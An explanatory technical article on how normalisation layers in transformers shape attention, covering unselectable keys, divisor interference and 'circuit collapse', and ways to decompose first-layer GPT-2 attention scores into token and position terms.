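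A large divisor pulls a token's score towards zero, so the token gets less attention than tokens that score well above zero and more than tokens that score well below. For example, if a token's divisor is so large that its score is practically 0, and ten other tokens each score 3, that token gets 0.5% of the attention weight. If the ten others each score −3, it gets 67%.

A larger divisor can therefore weaken a penalty. In the small head from the discussion of biases, a token with a score of −5 got a weight of 0.003 beside two tokens that scored 0. If other content made its divisor five times as large, its score would be −1 and its weight 0.16. That is still less than the weight of either other token, but it is no longer negligible.

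"Zero" here means the score without the key-side constants that cancel in the softmax. When that head had a key bias of 10, the raw scores were −30, −30 and −35, and the larger divisor would change the last to −31. So anyone applying the rule to recorded GPT-2 scores has to subtract these constants first.

According to *KeyDiff* (2025), most attention scores in decoder models (which generate text from left to right) are small and almost always negative. A large divisor helps a token when its score is negative, and Kamoda and colleagues found both a negative score and a large divisor at the first position in GPT-2.

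QK-norm removes both effects in a model without biases. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ scales the whole key by the same factor, so $\sigma_j$ cancels when QK-norm rescales the key. The keys of A and B are 1 and 0.283, and QK-norm turns both into 1, so the tokens tie again. The query's $\sigma_i$ cancels in the same way. In Qwen3, a token's divisor therefore has practically no influence on the attention pattern of the layer that computes the divisor.

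### Keys that no query can select

Without normalisation, some tokens can never receive the highest score, whatever the query. Brody and colleagues studied this problem. It means that the comparison in the A and B example was not necessarily fair before normalisation changed it.

They treat a score as the dot product of the normalised token vector and everything that multiplies it. In the notation used here,

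$$s_{ij} = u_i\cdot\hat{x}_j, \qquad u_i = \frac{\tilde{W}_K^\top q_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

up to constants that cancel. The vector $u_i$ is the effective query, and it has as many dimensions as the residual stream. What they call a "key" is the vector $\hat{x}_j$ that enters the attention block, before the key matrix acts on it.

Suppose four such vectors, without normalisation, are (3, 0), (−3, 3), (−3, −3) and (−1, 0). The fourth is the average of the other three, so for any query its score is the average of their scores and can't be higher than all of them. Even the query (−1, 0), which has the same direction as the fourth vector, gives scores of −3, 3, 3 and 1.

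The paper's theorem generalises this. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For every nonzero query, a vector in the interior of the hull scores lower than at least one other vector in the set. Brody and colleagues call such keys "unselectable".

Dividing each vector by its length solves the problem. In the example, the query (−1, 0) now gives scores of −1, 0.71, 0.71 and 1, so the fourth vector has the highest score. The normalised vectors all lie on a circle, and no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. The same is true of a sphere in any number of dimensions. A query that points in the same direction as a vector gives that vector the highest score, unless another token has the same normalised vector.

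An identity that Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, uses to rewrite attention as a distance shows why length causes the trouble. For any query $u$ and key $k$,

$$u\cdot k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|u|^2 + |k|^2 - |u-k|^2\right)$$

The first term is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax. Dot-product attention therefore favours the nearest key, with a bonus of $|k|^2/2$ for long ones. When all keys have the same length, the bonus cancels as well, and the nearest key always wins. (Balasubramanian calls the dot product "blind to key magnitude", by which he means that it lacks the $-|k|^2$ of a true distance. The score itself clearly does depend on the key's length.)

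A key becomes unselectable only when other keys surround it on all sides. A Technion web page about the paper simplifies this to one very long key making its neighbours unselectable, but one long key isn't enough. If there are only two keys, with lengths 1 and 10 and the same direction, a query of length 1 pointing the other way gives them scores of −1 and −10, so the shorter key scores higher.

Brody and colleagues leave out the learned scale and bias. Their conclusion still holds with both included, provided no entry of the scale is zero. The scale and bias turn the sphere into an ellipsoid, and no point on an ellipsoid is an average of its other points. A zero in the scale flattens the ellipsoid, so some tokens can end up inside it.

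### How often it happened in a small language model

To see whether unselectable keys occur in practice, Brody and colleagues built a language model based on GPT-2 with four layers and a residual stream of only eight dimensions. They trained it on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps, once with ordinary LayerNorm and once without the division, then counted unselectable keys on 1,000 passages from a question-answering dataset.

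| Share of unselectable keys | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the division | 51.0% | 32.2% | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| Model with LayerNorm, before the layer acts | 44.8% | 28.5% | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Model with LayerNorm, after the layer acts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the geometry and would appear in any model with distinct tokens. The first two rows are empirical. The second shows that a model trained with LayerNorm does not learn to keep its residual vectors out of the hull, presumably because nothing in training requires it.

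The unselectable tokens in film reviews included punctuation, but also "fun", "success" and "entertainment", which a model would need to judge whether a review was positive.

The model without the division also had higher training and test losses. These don't prove that unselectable keys harmed it, because removing the division also removes the stabilising effect on training that LayerNorm was designed for, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. An unselectable key can also still receive a fair share of attention, though not the largest share.

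### Paying equal attention to everything

LayerNorm's mean subtraction has a separate effect, which Brody and colleagues tested on a counting task. The model receives 50 tokens of up to 20 types and has to name the most frequent type. A simple solution is to give every token equal attention, which averages their values.

After mean subtraction, every normalised vector is orthogonal to (1, 1, ..., 1). An effective query in that direction therefore scores zero with every key, so the softmax spreads the weight evenly. Ten models with one layer, one head and eight dimensions learned to turn their queries towards this direction. Ten others, whose LayerNorm divided by each vector's size without subtracting the mean, also solved the task but needed about three times as many training steps.

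So mean subtraction made the solution easier to find, but the solution was possible without it. A query of zero also gives equal attention, and the query and key matrices could learn to do the subtraction themselves.

A learned scale changes the direction. Apart from the constant bias, LayerNorm's outputs are then orthogonal to the vector with entries $1/\gamma_1, 1/\gamma_2$ and so on, because multiplying by these entries undoes the scale. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves that LayerNorm always leaves one such direction without variation between tokens, and that RMSNorm does not. Llama-type models use RMSNorm, so they don't get this shortcut from their normalisation layers.

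Trained models may not need mean subtraction. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that the hidden vectors of the trained models it examined had almost no component along (1, 1, ..., 1), even before normalisation. The component was smaller still in models trained with RMSNorm. Mean subtraction therefore removes almost nothing in such models once they are trained, although it may have helped earlier in training.

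### Larger models

Both experiments used eight dimensions. The division has a weaker effect in larger models, and Brody and colleagues suggest this is because a vector is less likely to fall inside the hull of the others when there are more dimensions.

A rough calculation supports them. If one of 1,024 independent random vectors whose entries have variance 1 is used as the query, its score with itself is about $d$, the number of dimensions. Its scores with the others have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d}$, and the largest of these 1,023 scores is typically a little over three standard deviations. With eight dimensions, the vector scores about 8 with itself and about 9 with the highest-scoring other vector, so this query fails to select its own vector. With 768 dimensions, the two scores are about 768 and 90. Real token vectors are not independent, but they would have to be strongly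 dependent to close that gap.

This calculation applies to the vectors that enter the attention block, but a head has far fewer dimensions, and its key matrix does not preserve length. A third token, C = (3, 9, 3, 1), has a divisor of 5, so its first coordinate after normalisation is 0.6. Because the normalised vectors of A, B and C all have length 2, an effective query that could point anywhere in four dimensions could give any of them the highest score. But the head reads only the first coordinate, which is 1 for A, 0.6 for C and 0.283 for B. A positive query gives A the highest score and a negative one gives B the highest, so no query favours C over both, and C's weight never rises above about 34%.

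In trained models, the key matrix does produce keys of different lengths. Balasubramanian measured nine GPT-2 and Pythia models on 150 passages and found that the standard deviation of key length, averaged over layers, was between 15% and 31% of the mean. Even in the most uniform layer, at 11%, key length varied more than it would for random keys. But *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) found that in 99.8% of 5,888 heads from 16 models, the largest squared key length was at most five times the average, so the longest key was at most about 2.2 times the typical length.

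Balasubramanian also found that, in heads with 64 to 256 dimensions, eight dimensions account for between 57% and 89% of the variation in distances between keys. This suggests that keys inside a head could be crowded even in models with thousands of dimensions in the residual stream. But the remaining variation may be enough to keep each key outside the hull, and he did not count unselectable keys.

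The models also use these differences in length. Tao and colleagues took language models with 190 million parameters and swapped key lengths between different texts without changing the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with QK-norm, where key lengths are almost the same. Key length depends on a token's direction as well as its divisor, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the useful information came from the divisor.

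### Why a selectable key may never be selected

A key is selectable if some possible query would give it the highest score. A trained head can select that key only if a token in the text produces such a query.

The queries that tokens produce may cover few directions. *KeyDiff* reports that most queries in a head point close to the direction of the average query, and most keys close to that of the average key. The keys with very large attention weights point away from the average key and towards the average query. In such a head, an ordinary key could get the highest score for some possible query, but such a query would rarely occur.

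The query also has to be long enough. If two normalised vectors have length $\sqrt{d}$ and an angle $\theta$ between them, an effective query pointing straight at one of them separates their scores by

$$|u|\sqrt{d}\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

At 60 degrees the last factor is 0.5, but at 10 degrees it is 0.015, so separating the closer pair by the same amount requires a query vector 33 times as long. The separation also has to be large in a long text. For one token to get half the weight against a thousand others with equal scores, its score must be about 6.9 higher than theirs. A key can therefore have the highest score for some query and still lose most of the attention to its neighbours.

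Finally, training has to find the solution. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) gave all keys the same length inside the head but let the lengths of the queries vary, so that long keys could not "steal attention globally". The head itself can then select any distinct key. In a ViT-Tiny image classifier, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.6% to 73.4%, averaged over three training runs. Three versions of QK-norm, which also fix the length of the queries, reached 71.6% to 72.5%.

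QUEST was also tested on a task in which a one-layer, one-head model had to find the vector that held the answer. A reliable clue marked that vector in every example, and an easier clue marked it in about half. Across many training settings, QUEST learned the reliable clue in 58% of runs, more often than standard attention did. In the failed runs with standard attention, the keys with the easier clue had grown longer during training, and the model had learned to attend only to them.

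Almost none of the QK-norm runs learned the task, although QK-norm, like QUEST, gives keys nearly equal lengths. Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the failures to losing information about the answer that was in the vector's length. That can't be the whole explanation, because QUEST also discards the key's length. QUEST may succeed more often because it allows the sharpness of attention to vary between queries, but 42% of its runs still failed.

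## Can unrelated information in a token disturb where a head looks?

A head that reads only one kind of information, such as a token's position, can still be affected by the rest of the token's vector, because the rest also contributes to the divisor used in normalisation. Menary and colleagues worked out when this interference would make a head switch to the wrong token. They caused such switches in a small model trained on addition by adding artificial noise of the same kind, but they did not observe the interference arising naturally.

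### A head that looks for the previous token

The main example is the induction circuit, a two-step mechanism that interpretability researchers have found in language models. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the circuit predicts "Potter". In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the previous position and copies that token's identity, so the vector for "Potter" records that the preceding word was "Harry". In a later layer, a head at the second "Harry" attends to the token whose recorded predecessor is "Harry", which is "Potter", and copies it forward.

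The early head needs only position. In a model like GPT-2, which adds position to the residual stream, we can write a token's vector as a sum of components for position, word and preceding word. Without normalisation, the query and key matrices can pick out the position component and discard the others. With RMSNorm in front of the block, a matrix $P_{\text{pos}}$ that picks out position gives

$$P_{\text{pos}}\,\hat{x} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;x_{\text{pos}}}{|x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{word}} + x_{\text{prev}}|}$$

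The word has gone from the numerator but is still in the denominator.

Suppose every token's vector consists only of a position component of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a word component of length 4. Every vector then has length 5. At some position, the previous token scores 10 and the token two back scores 9.5. Suppose the token two back is then replaced with a word whose component has length 3.65. Its vector's length falls to 4.72, so after normalisation its key is about 6% larger and its score rises to 10.05. The head now gives the most weight to the token two back instead of the previous token, although no position has changed.

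In Llama-type models, which encode position by rotation, a previous-token head could rely on a component that all tokens share. The normalisation layer also divides this component by the size of each token's vector, so unrelated information that changes the size can still disturb where the head looks.

### What complete separation requires

For the head to read position undisturbed, the length of the whole vector must not depend on the word or on anything else. With two components, the squared length is

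$$|x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{word}}|^2 = |x_{\text{pos}}|^2 + |x_{\text{word}}|^2 + 2\,x_{\text{pos}}\cdot x_{\text{word}}$$

Menary and colleagues conclude that each component must have a constant length and be orthogonal to the others. If word components differed in length, changing the word would change the total. The dot product of the position and word components must also be constant, and they argue that if it weren't zero, knowing the position would narrow down the word. All position components therefore lie on one sphere and all word components on another, at right angles to it. They call this arrangement "orthogonal spheres".

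Fixing the length of each component removes one of its degrees of freedom. With RMSNorm, a stream of $d$ dimensions that holds $N_s$ separate kinds of information has $d - N_s$ degrees of freedom left for attention to use, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes one more. Ten kinds of information in 768 dimensions leave 758, a trivial loss. But if the model divided the same stream into 384 two-dimensional components, it would lose half. A one-dimensional component could hold only two values, $+c$ and $-c$, so it could store a yes or no but not a quantity.

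Models can also store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly orthogonal directions, which researchers call superposition. A model that does this can't satisfy the orthogonality condition exactly.

Terms in the squared length can offset one another, so orthogonal spheres are not the only solution. The proof misses this because it assumes that each term must be constant by itself. Take the vectors (3, 4, 12), (3, 12, 4) and (4, 3, 12), where the first entry encodes position, the second encodes the word, and the third brings the length to 13. A head that reads the first entry gets the same number from (3, 4, 12) and (3, 12, 4), even though the words differ and neither position nor word has a constant length. A feed-forward block could in principle approximate such a balancing entry. Menary and colleagues measured only the total length of vectors, which can't distinguish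 a balancing entry from orthogonal spheres.

A large component shared by all tokens would reduce the interference but not remove it. If every vector has a component of 100 in one direction and the rest of the vector has a length between 10 and 20, the total length varies only from 100.5 to 102.

Researchers who choose a transformer's weights by hand, to prove what the architecture can compute, have run into the same problem. One construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) encodes position $x$ by applying LayerNorm to $(x, 1, -x, -1)$. Two such codes score highest when their positions match, but only slightly, so a query for position 10 scores 4 with position 10 and 3.9998 with position 9. If the residual stream holds anything else, LayerNorm divides each code by a different number, and a difference of 0.01% is enough to make position 9 score higher.

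The *Cookbook* solves this by applying a linear map before the normalisation layer to erase everything except the code. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also allows such a map, under the name "projected pre-norm", but ordinary language models don't have one. According to *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), newer designs that normalise each block's output don't need the map, because blocks can write values that are already normalised.

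*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) keeps standard normalisation and changes how vectors encode information. Each vector is made up of pairs of entries, with one +1 and one −1 in each pair. All vectors then have the same length, and LayerNorm without a learned scale or bias leaves them unchanged. A standard transformer can therefore keep unrelated information completely separate, but it needs two entries for each yes-or-no value.

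### When a focused head switches token

In the first example, scores of 10 and 9.5 gave the previous token only 62% of the weight. If the head's query were ten times as long, the scores would be 100 and 95, and the previous token would get 99.3%. But if the rival token's key then grew by 6%, its score would rise to 100.7, and it would take about two-thirds of the weight. Menary and colleagues use the term "circuit collapse" for cases where noise in the queries and keys makes a head that concentrates on one token switch to another. In an induction circuit, the "Potter" token would then store the wrong preceding word, and the later head would fail to find "Potter".

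The condition for a switch is short. Let $s_*$ be the score of the token that the head selects and $s_t$ the score of a rival, and let interference multiply their keys by $1+\kappa_*$ and $1+\kappa_t$. The rival overtakes when

$$s_t\,(1+\kappa_t) > s_*\,(1+\kappa_*)$$

If both scores are positive, this is the same as

$$\frac{s_*}{s_t} < \frac{1+\kappa_t}{1+\kappa_*}$$

For scores of 10 and 9.5, the left side is 1.053, so if the selected key stays the same, the rival must grow by just over 5% to overtake it. Lengthening the query doesn't change this ratio, so sharpening the head this way makes it no more resistant to a switch.

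The signs of the scores also matter. If the selected token scores −9.5 and the rival −10, the rival scores higher once its key shrinks by more than 5%, because shrinking the key moves a negative score towards zero. If the selected token has a positive score and all the others have negative ones, changes in key length cannot alter which token scores highest.

The ratio also depends on how similar the keys are. Suppose all keys start at the same length and the query points in the direction of the selected key. Another key at an angle $\theta$ to the selected one will overtake its score once that other key has grown by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$, or roughly $1 + \theta^2/2$ for small angles. Growth of 6% is enough at angles up to about 19 degrees, and growth of 20% is enough at angles up to about 34 degrees.

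Neighbouring positions often have similar codes. The addition model described below started training with position codes made of 32 waves, whose periods ranged from 3 to 1,000 tokens. If the periods are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the codes of adjacent positions have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.83. A head that found the previous token by comparing these codes directly would switch to one of that token's neighbours if the neighbour's key grew about 20% longer. Training can widen this margin by giving more weight to the waves that change quickly from token to token.

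### Noise in an addition model

Menary and colleagues trained a pre-norm transformer to add and subtract whole numbers, for example 453 + 16 + 17 − (−846) = 1332, with one token per character. The model had ten layers, twelve heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. The training sums contained three, four or six numbers of two or three digits each. On new sums of this kind, the model predicted 91.4% of the characters in the answers correctly, and its mistakes were mostly in the last digits.

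They first measured how much the lengths of the residual vectors varied. For each head, they compared each vector's length with the median and weighted it by the attention the vector received, so vectors the head ignored hardly counted. They left out the start-of-sequence token. In the main model, 90% of the weighted vectors were within 20% of the median length. That range grew to roughly 30% when they included two variants, one with eight layers and one with a wider stream and harder sums.

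To simulate interference, they then multiplied the lengths of queries and keys by random factors. They counted a switch when a head had put at least 95% of its weight on one token and the noise gave a different token the most weight. The noise level at which 1% of these focused patterns switched was 11% in the main model, 7.5% in the eight-layer model and 5.5% in the wider one. When the new token also had to get at least 95% of the weight, the main model needed 17% noise.

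The 11% is a root-mean-square value. Because the noise was uniform, the individual factors ranged up to 19% either side of 1, which is close to the natural range of vector lengths in the same model. The weights could adapt to the natural lengths during training, whereas the noise was new and unpredictable, so the result doesn't imply that 1% of the model's focused heads normally attend to the wrong token.

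Noise in all layers at once did far more damage. When Menary and colleagues disturbed queries, keys and values throughout the network by 1%, accuracy fell by at least 10%, and by at least 20% in the eight-layer variant. Switching can't explain this, because noise of about 1% in the queries and keys of focused heads had little effect. Most of the loss came from heads that put less than 70% of their attention on any single token.

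The theory predicts this difference. A focused head returns almost exactly the value of one token, and a small change in scores barely affects that output, whereas the same change noticeably alters the output of a head that mixes several values. But the less focused patterns may also be more common or matter more to the answer, and disturbances in early layers have more layers over which to accumulate. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

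### Normalising after the projection

If the shared divisor causes the problem, one remedy is to normalise after each head has extracted the information it uses. Menary and colleagues tested this with QKV-Norm, which removes the normalisation layer at the attention block's input and instead normalises each head's queries, keys and values. A head that reads only position then divides by the size of its position vector, so the word has no effect. The components no longer need to have constant lengths or be at right angles to each other, as long as a linear map can separate them.

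They trained an addition model of each type and compared the share of correct characters:

| Numbers in the sum | Pre-norm | QKV-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 6, as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 66.7% | 46.8% |

The results on unfamiliar sums count against the idea that interference was limiting the pre-norm model. Menary and colleagues expected a fully trained model to manage interference on familiar inputs but to have problems with new combinations of information. Yet the pre-norm model, which is exposed to interference, did better on new combinations, by 20 percentage points on the longest sums.

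QKV-Norm changes more than the interference, so the comparison doesn't show that interference is harmless. Many heads in the pre-norm model put nearly all their weight on one token, but heads in the QKV-Norm model rarely did. Normalising the query and key also discards the length of what the head reads, which may have been useful. The paper's error margins, all below 0.1 points, cover only the choice of test sums. It lists one random seed for the main models, so retraining them could give a different gap.

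QKV-Norm did train more reliably at high learning rates, where large pre-norm models sometimes failed to learn at all.

### Are vector sizes steady in larger models?

If vectors in large models have nearly equal lengths, interference will be small, whatever makes the lengths equal. The evidence suggests that lengths are fairly uniform across tokens, except for a few special ones.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that residual vectors in models with 7 to 120 billion parameters have similar lengths, so they concentrate in a thin shell. Its geometric measurements use the last token of each prompt, which means they compare vectors from different texts. For attention, the relevant comparison is between tokens in the same text.

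In another experiment, Guda left about fifteen dimensions of the vector unchanged at one early layer and halved the rest. This should reduce the divisor and so make those fifteen dimensions considerably larger after normalisation. The predictions changed very little, with a KL divergence of 0.047, compared with 2.85 when the rest of the vector was scrambled instead. So the models tolerated a large change in size much better than a change in direction. The experiment did not test what happens when one key grows relative to another, which is what makes a head switch.

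*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared linear probes trained to recover the grammatical links between words from residual vectors before and after LayerNorm. At their best layers, the probes scored 0.7755 before normalisation and 0.7741 after it. The difference averaged 0.005 across layers and exceeded 0.015 only in the deepest layers, where the vectors grow sharply. Dividing each token's vector by a different amount evidently did little to obscure grammar. However, the researchers trained separate probes for the two conditions, and a probe can tolerate small errors in many distances, whereas a head focused on one token fails if any other token gets a higher attention score.

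*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, excluding the first token, value vectors were similar enough in length to treat their lengths as constant. But keys, which determine the attention pattern, varied noticeably in length in Balasubramanian's measurements, although some of that variation comes from the key matrix rather than the normalisation divisor.

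Steady vector lengths don't show that a model has learned to avoid interference, because a vector with many independent random entries has a nearly constant length anyway. With 512 normally distributed entries, the standard deviation of the length is only about 3% of the mean. If the lengths in the addition model followed a bell curve, having 90% of them within 20% of the median would imply a standard deviation of about 12%, which is more than independent random entries would produce.

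The QKV-Norm model is a better comparison because its attention heads don't need vectors of steady length. Its vector lengths did vary more, which suggests that pre-norm somewhat encourages the model to keep them even. But in the eight-layer variant, the difference in variation between the two designs was much smaller. Both designs also kept LayerNorm before the feed-forward blocks, where uneven lengths could cause the same interference.

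The special tokens have much longer vectors than the others. In GPT-2, the first token's vector is close to ten times as long as the rest, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose vectors are an ordinary length up to layer 22 and then become several orders of magnitude longer. These tokens can occur anywhere in a text, including more than a thousand tokens in, and usually carry little meaning.

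In some tokens, unrelated content swamps what a head might otherwise read. Sun and colleagues examined tokens in Llama 2 7B whose vectors have extremely large values in a few dimensions. The normalisation layer divides the whole vector by a number that those few dimensions largely determine, so everything else in it shrinks almost to nothing. The tokens' vectors differed before the large values appeared but pointed in nearly the same direction afterwards, leaving little specific to each token for the heads to read.

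## How are these effects measured at each position?

Researchers measure the effects of normalisation on attention by recording the divisor that normalisation applies to each token, splitting attention scores into parts, and changing one part at a time to see how the attention pattern changes. They can do most of this from the weights alone in the first layer of GPT-2. In deeper layers they usually hold the divisor fixed, so they miss some of its effect.

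### Recording the divisor and folding the weights

The simplest measurement is to run a text through the model and save the normalisation divisor at every position in every layer. This takes little storage because all the heads in an attention block share one normalisation layer. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the twelve attention blocks of the smallest GPT-2 use 12,288 divisors, while their heads produce about 76 million attention weights.

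In the first layer, the divisor can be calculated without running the model on a text, because the residual stream there contains only a token embedding and a position embedding. Kamoda and colleagues found almost no covariance between the two, so the squared divisor is approximately the sum of their variances. The position embedding's variance is nearly constant except at the two ends of the context window, so most differences between first-layer divisors come from the tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found that changing the token at a fixed position changes the length of the vector by up to about 20% either way.

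Recording the divisor at each position shows which tokens are unusual, but not whether any attention head responds to them. A token with twice the usual divisor may also have twice the usual component in the direction a head reads, which makes its attention score ordinary. To find out, a researcher also needs the score's numerator, which is calculated using the folded weights.

Folding is easy to check by comparing the model's outputs before and after, but folding alone gives no information about a particular text. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, folds the weights automatically when it loads a model, as Gibson notes. Its query and key matrices are therefore not directly comparable with the original ones.

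### Six terms in the first layer of GPT-2

With folded weights, a researcher can split each score further. Let $t_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ the embedding of the position, both with their means subtracted. The vector before the division is then $t_i + p_i$. The comparison term becomes four products and the query-independent term becomes two:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s_{ij} = \frac{t_i^\top\tilde{M}t_j + p_i^\top\tilde{M}p_j + p_i^\top\tilde{M}t_j + t_i^\top\tilde{M}p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{v\cdot t_j + v\cdot p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

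Here $\tilde{M} = \tilde{W}_Q^\top\tilde{W}_K$, and $v$ is again the fixed direction $\tilde{W}_K^\top c_Q$. Kamoda and colleagues derived this split, shown here without the constants that cancel in the softmax.

| Term | A high value means that the head favours |
|---|---|
| Token with token | a certain key token when the current token is, say, "iens" |
| Position with position | a certain key position when the query is at, say, position 500 |
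| Position with token | a certain key token when the query is at position 500 |
| Token with position | a certain key position when the current token is "iens" |
| Token alone | a certain key token for every query |
| Position alone | a certain key position for every query |

The six terms add up exactly to the part of the score that shapes the pattern. But none of them depends only on tokens or only on positions, because every term contains the key's divisor, $\sigma_j$, which depends on both. To plot the position-with-position term from the weights alone, Kamoda and colleagues had to choose a value for $\sigma_j$. They used its average over GPT-2's vocabulary, and also plotted the term with the largest and smallest divisors. The average counts each vocabulary item once, so a rare word fragment influences it as much as "the" does.

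The boundary between token and position is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves their sums unchanged, so the model behaves the same, but some of the score moves from the position terms to the token terms. The position-alone term keeps its shape across positions with an ordinary divisor, because the change subtracts nearly the same amount at each of them, but the position-with-position term can change shape. Researchers could fix the boundary by convention, for example by requiring the position embeddings to average to zero.

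### What the terms look like across positions

In heads 1 and 7, which Kamoda and colleagues examined most closely, the position-alone term rises with the key's position, apart from some exceptions at the ends of the context window. This favours nearby tokens because a query can't attend to later positions, so the term is highest for the closest keys it can attend to.

If the rise is a straight line with slope $a$, after division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the term multiplies the weight of key $j$ by

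$$e^{aj} = e^{ai}\,e^{-a(i-j)}$$

The first factor is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax. The second shrinks exponentially with distance, at the same rate for every query. With a slope of 0.1, a key ten tokens back gets 37% as much weight as the current token, if nothing else distinguishes them. The effect resembles ALiBi, a method that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. GPT-2 has no such rule, so it must have learned this effect in training.

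The position-with-position term looks like a wave. For a query at position 500, it rises and falls across the earlier positions and is high close to the query. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two position terms and applied the softmax, most of the weight went to nearby tokens and the wave almost disappeared. The softmax suppresses the distant crests because it is exponential. A crest 5 points below the highest score gets only 0.7% of the highest weight.

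This prediction was then compared with the average attention weights GPT-2 produced on web text for queries at position 500. Head 7 behaved as predicted and gave high weights to the nearest tokens.

Based on its position terms, head 1 should have attended mainly to the current token, but the observed weights differed. Kamoda and colleagues attribute this to the token-with-token term, which gives very high scores to copies of the current token. After division by 8, the square root of the head dimension, this term ranges from about −6 to 16 in head 1, while the position-with-position term stays between about −5 and 0. A distant copy of the current token can therefore easily outscore a different token nearby.

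In head 7, the token-with-token term ranges only from about −4 to 4, and it tends to be higher for pairs of different tokens that belong together. For the token "iens", the highest-scoring key in the vocabulary is " sap", which completes "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well the term ranks common word pairs above rare ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1 scored 0.40.

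The position terms alone can predict a head's average attention pattern when the token terms are small or average out, but not when the head mainly matches tokens. The six-term split is still exact in both cases.

### Deleting a term and comparing the patterns

One way to test a term's influence is to subtract its contribution to each score in a row, apply the softmax again and compare the new attention pattern with the old one. This is a better guide than the term's size, because a large term that is the same for every key has no effect on the pattern.

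There are two common measures of the difference. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight. If $a$ is the original pattern and $a'$ the altered one,

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |a'_j - a_j|$$

Suppose the original attention pattern is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and deleting a term changes it to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3, so 30% of the attention has moved to different tokens.

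The KL divergence of the altered pattern from the original is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(a'\,\|\,a) = \sum_j a'_j\ln\frac{a'_j}{a_j}$$

In the same example this gives

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx -0.224 + 0.122 + 0.330 \approx 0.23$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two patterns gives 0.20.

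Total variation distance and KL divergence can rank changes in attention differently. If a head's weights move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence, with the altered pattern first, is 0.02. If they move from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.899 and 0.101, the distance is still 0.1 but the divergence is 0.37. KL divergence in this direction is especially sensitive to new attention on a token that the head had almost ignored. Total variation is easier to interpret if the aim is only to measure how much attention moved.

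Kamoda and colleagues used KL divergence in this direction. In heads 1 and 7, the token-with-token term and both position terms had relatively large effects, while the two mixed terms had smaller ones. The token-alone term, which is related to how common a token is, also had a large effect.

Deleting terms one at a time can miss terms that have the same effect. Suppose two terms each add 6 to the score of one key, and the other three keys score 0. The first key gets almost all the attention weight. Deleting either term alone still leaves it with 99.3%, so both look unimportant, but deleting both leaves it with 25%. A small effect from deleting one term therefore shows only that the pattern doesn't depend on that term while the others are present.

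The test also measures only the attention pattern. To find out whether the model uses a term, researchers have to run the rest of the model with the altered pattern and measure its output. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, did this with a small model that matches captions to one-dimensional images of two objects. For this analysis they trained a one-layer version without LayerNorm, so their split of the attention scores into token and position terms involved no divisor. One head favoured the object on the right because its scores rose from left to right, and the rise came from the term that pairs the query token with the key's position. When they removed this term, the model's accuracy at telling left from right dropped to nearly chance (50%).

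### Replacing the divisor with an average

To test whether differences between divisors matter, a researcher can give every token the same typical divisor and see how much the attention pattern changes. This is better than deleting the divisor, which would change the size of every score. It is best to run the test separately for queries and keys, because their divisors affect the pattern in different ways.

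Scores contain $1/\sigma$, so the result depends on whether $\sigma$ is averaged before or after it is inverted. If two tokens have $\sigma$ values of 1 and 3, the average of $1/\sigma$ is 0.67, but one divided by the average $\sigma$ is 0.5.

Averaging is less useful for the bias, because $c_Q$ is already the same for every token. A researcher could instead replace the query-independent term with its average at each position, taken over many texts. This keeps the head's fixed preference for certain positions and removes its fixed preference for certain tokens. Averaging the term over the keys in a row is less informative, because it has the same effect as deleting the term.

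Gibson tested a refined version of the constant divisor on the first layer of GPT-2. In the notation used here, he approximated the key at position $j$, for a query at position $i$, as

$$\frac{\tilde{W}_K(t_j+p_j)}{\sigma_j} \approx \frac{\tilde{W}_K(t_j+p_i)}{\sigma(t_j+p_i)} + \frac{\tilde{W}_K(p_j-p_i)}{\bar{\sigma}_j}$$

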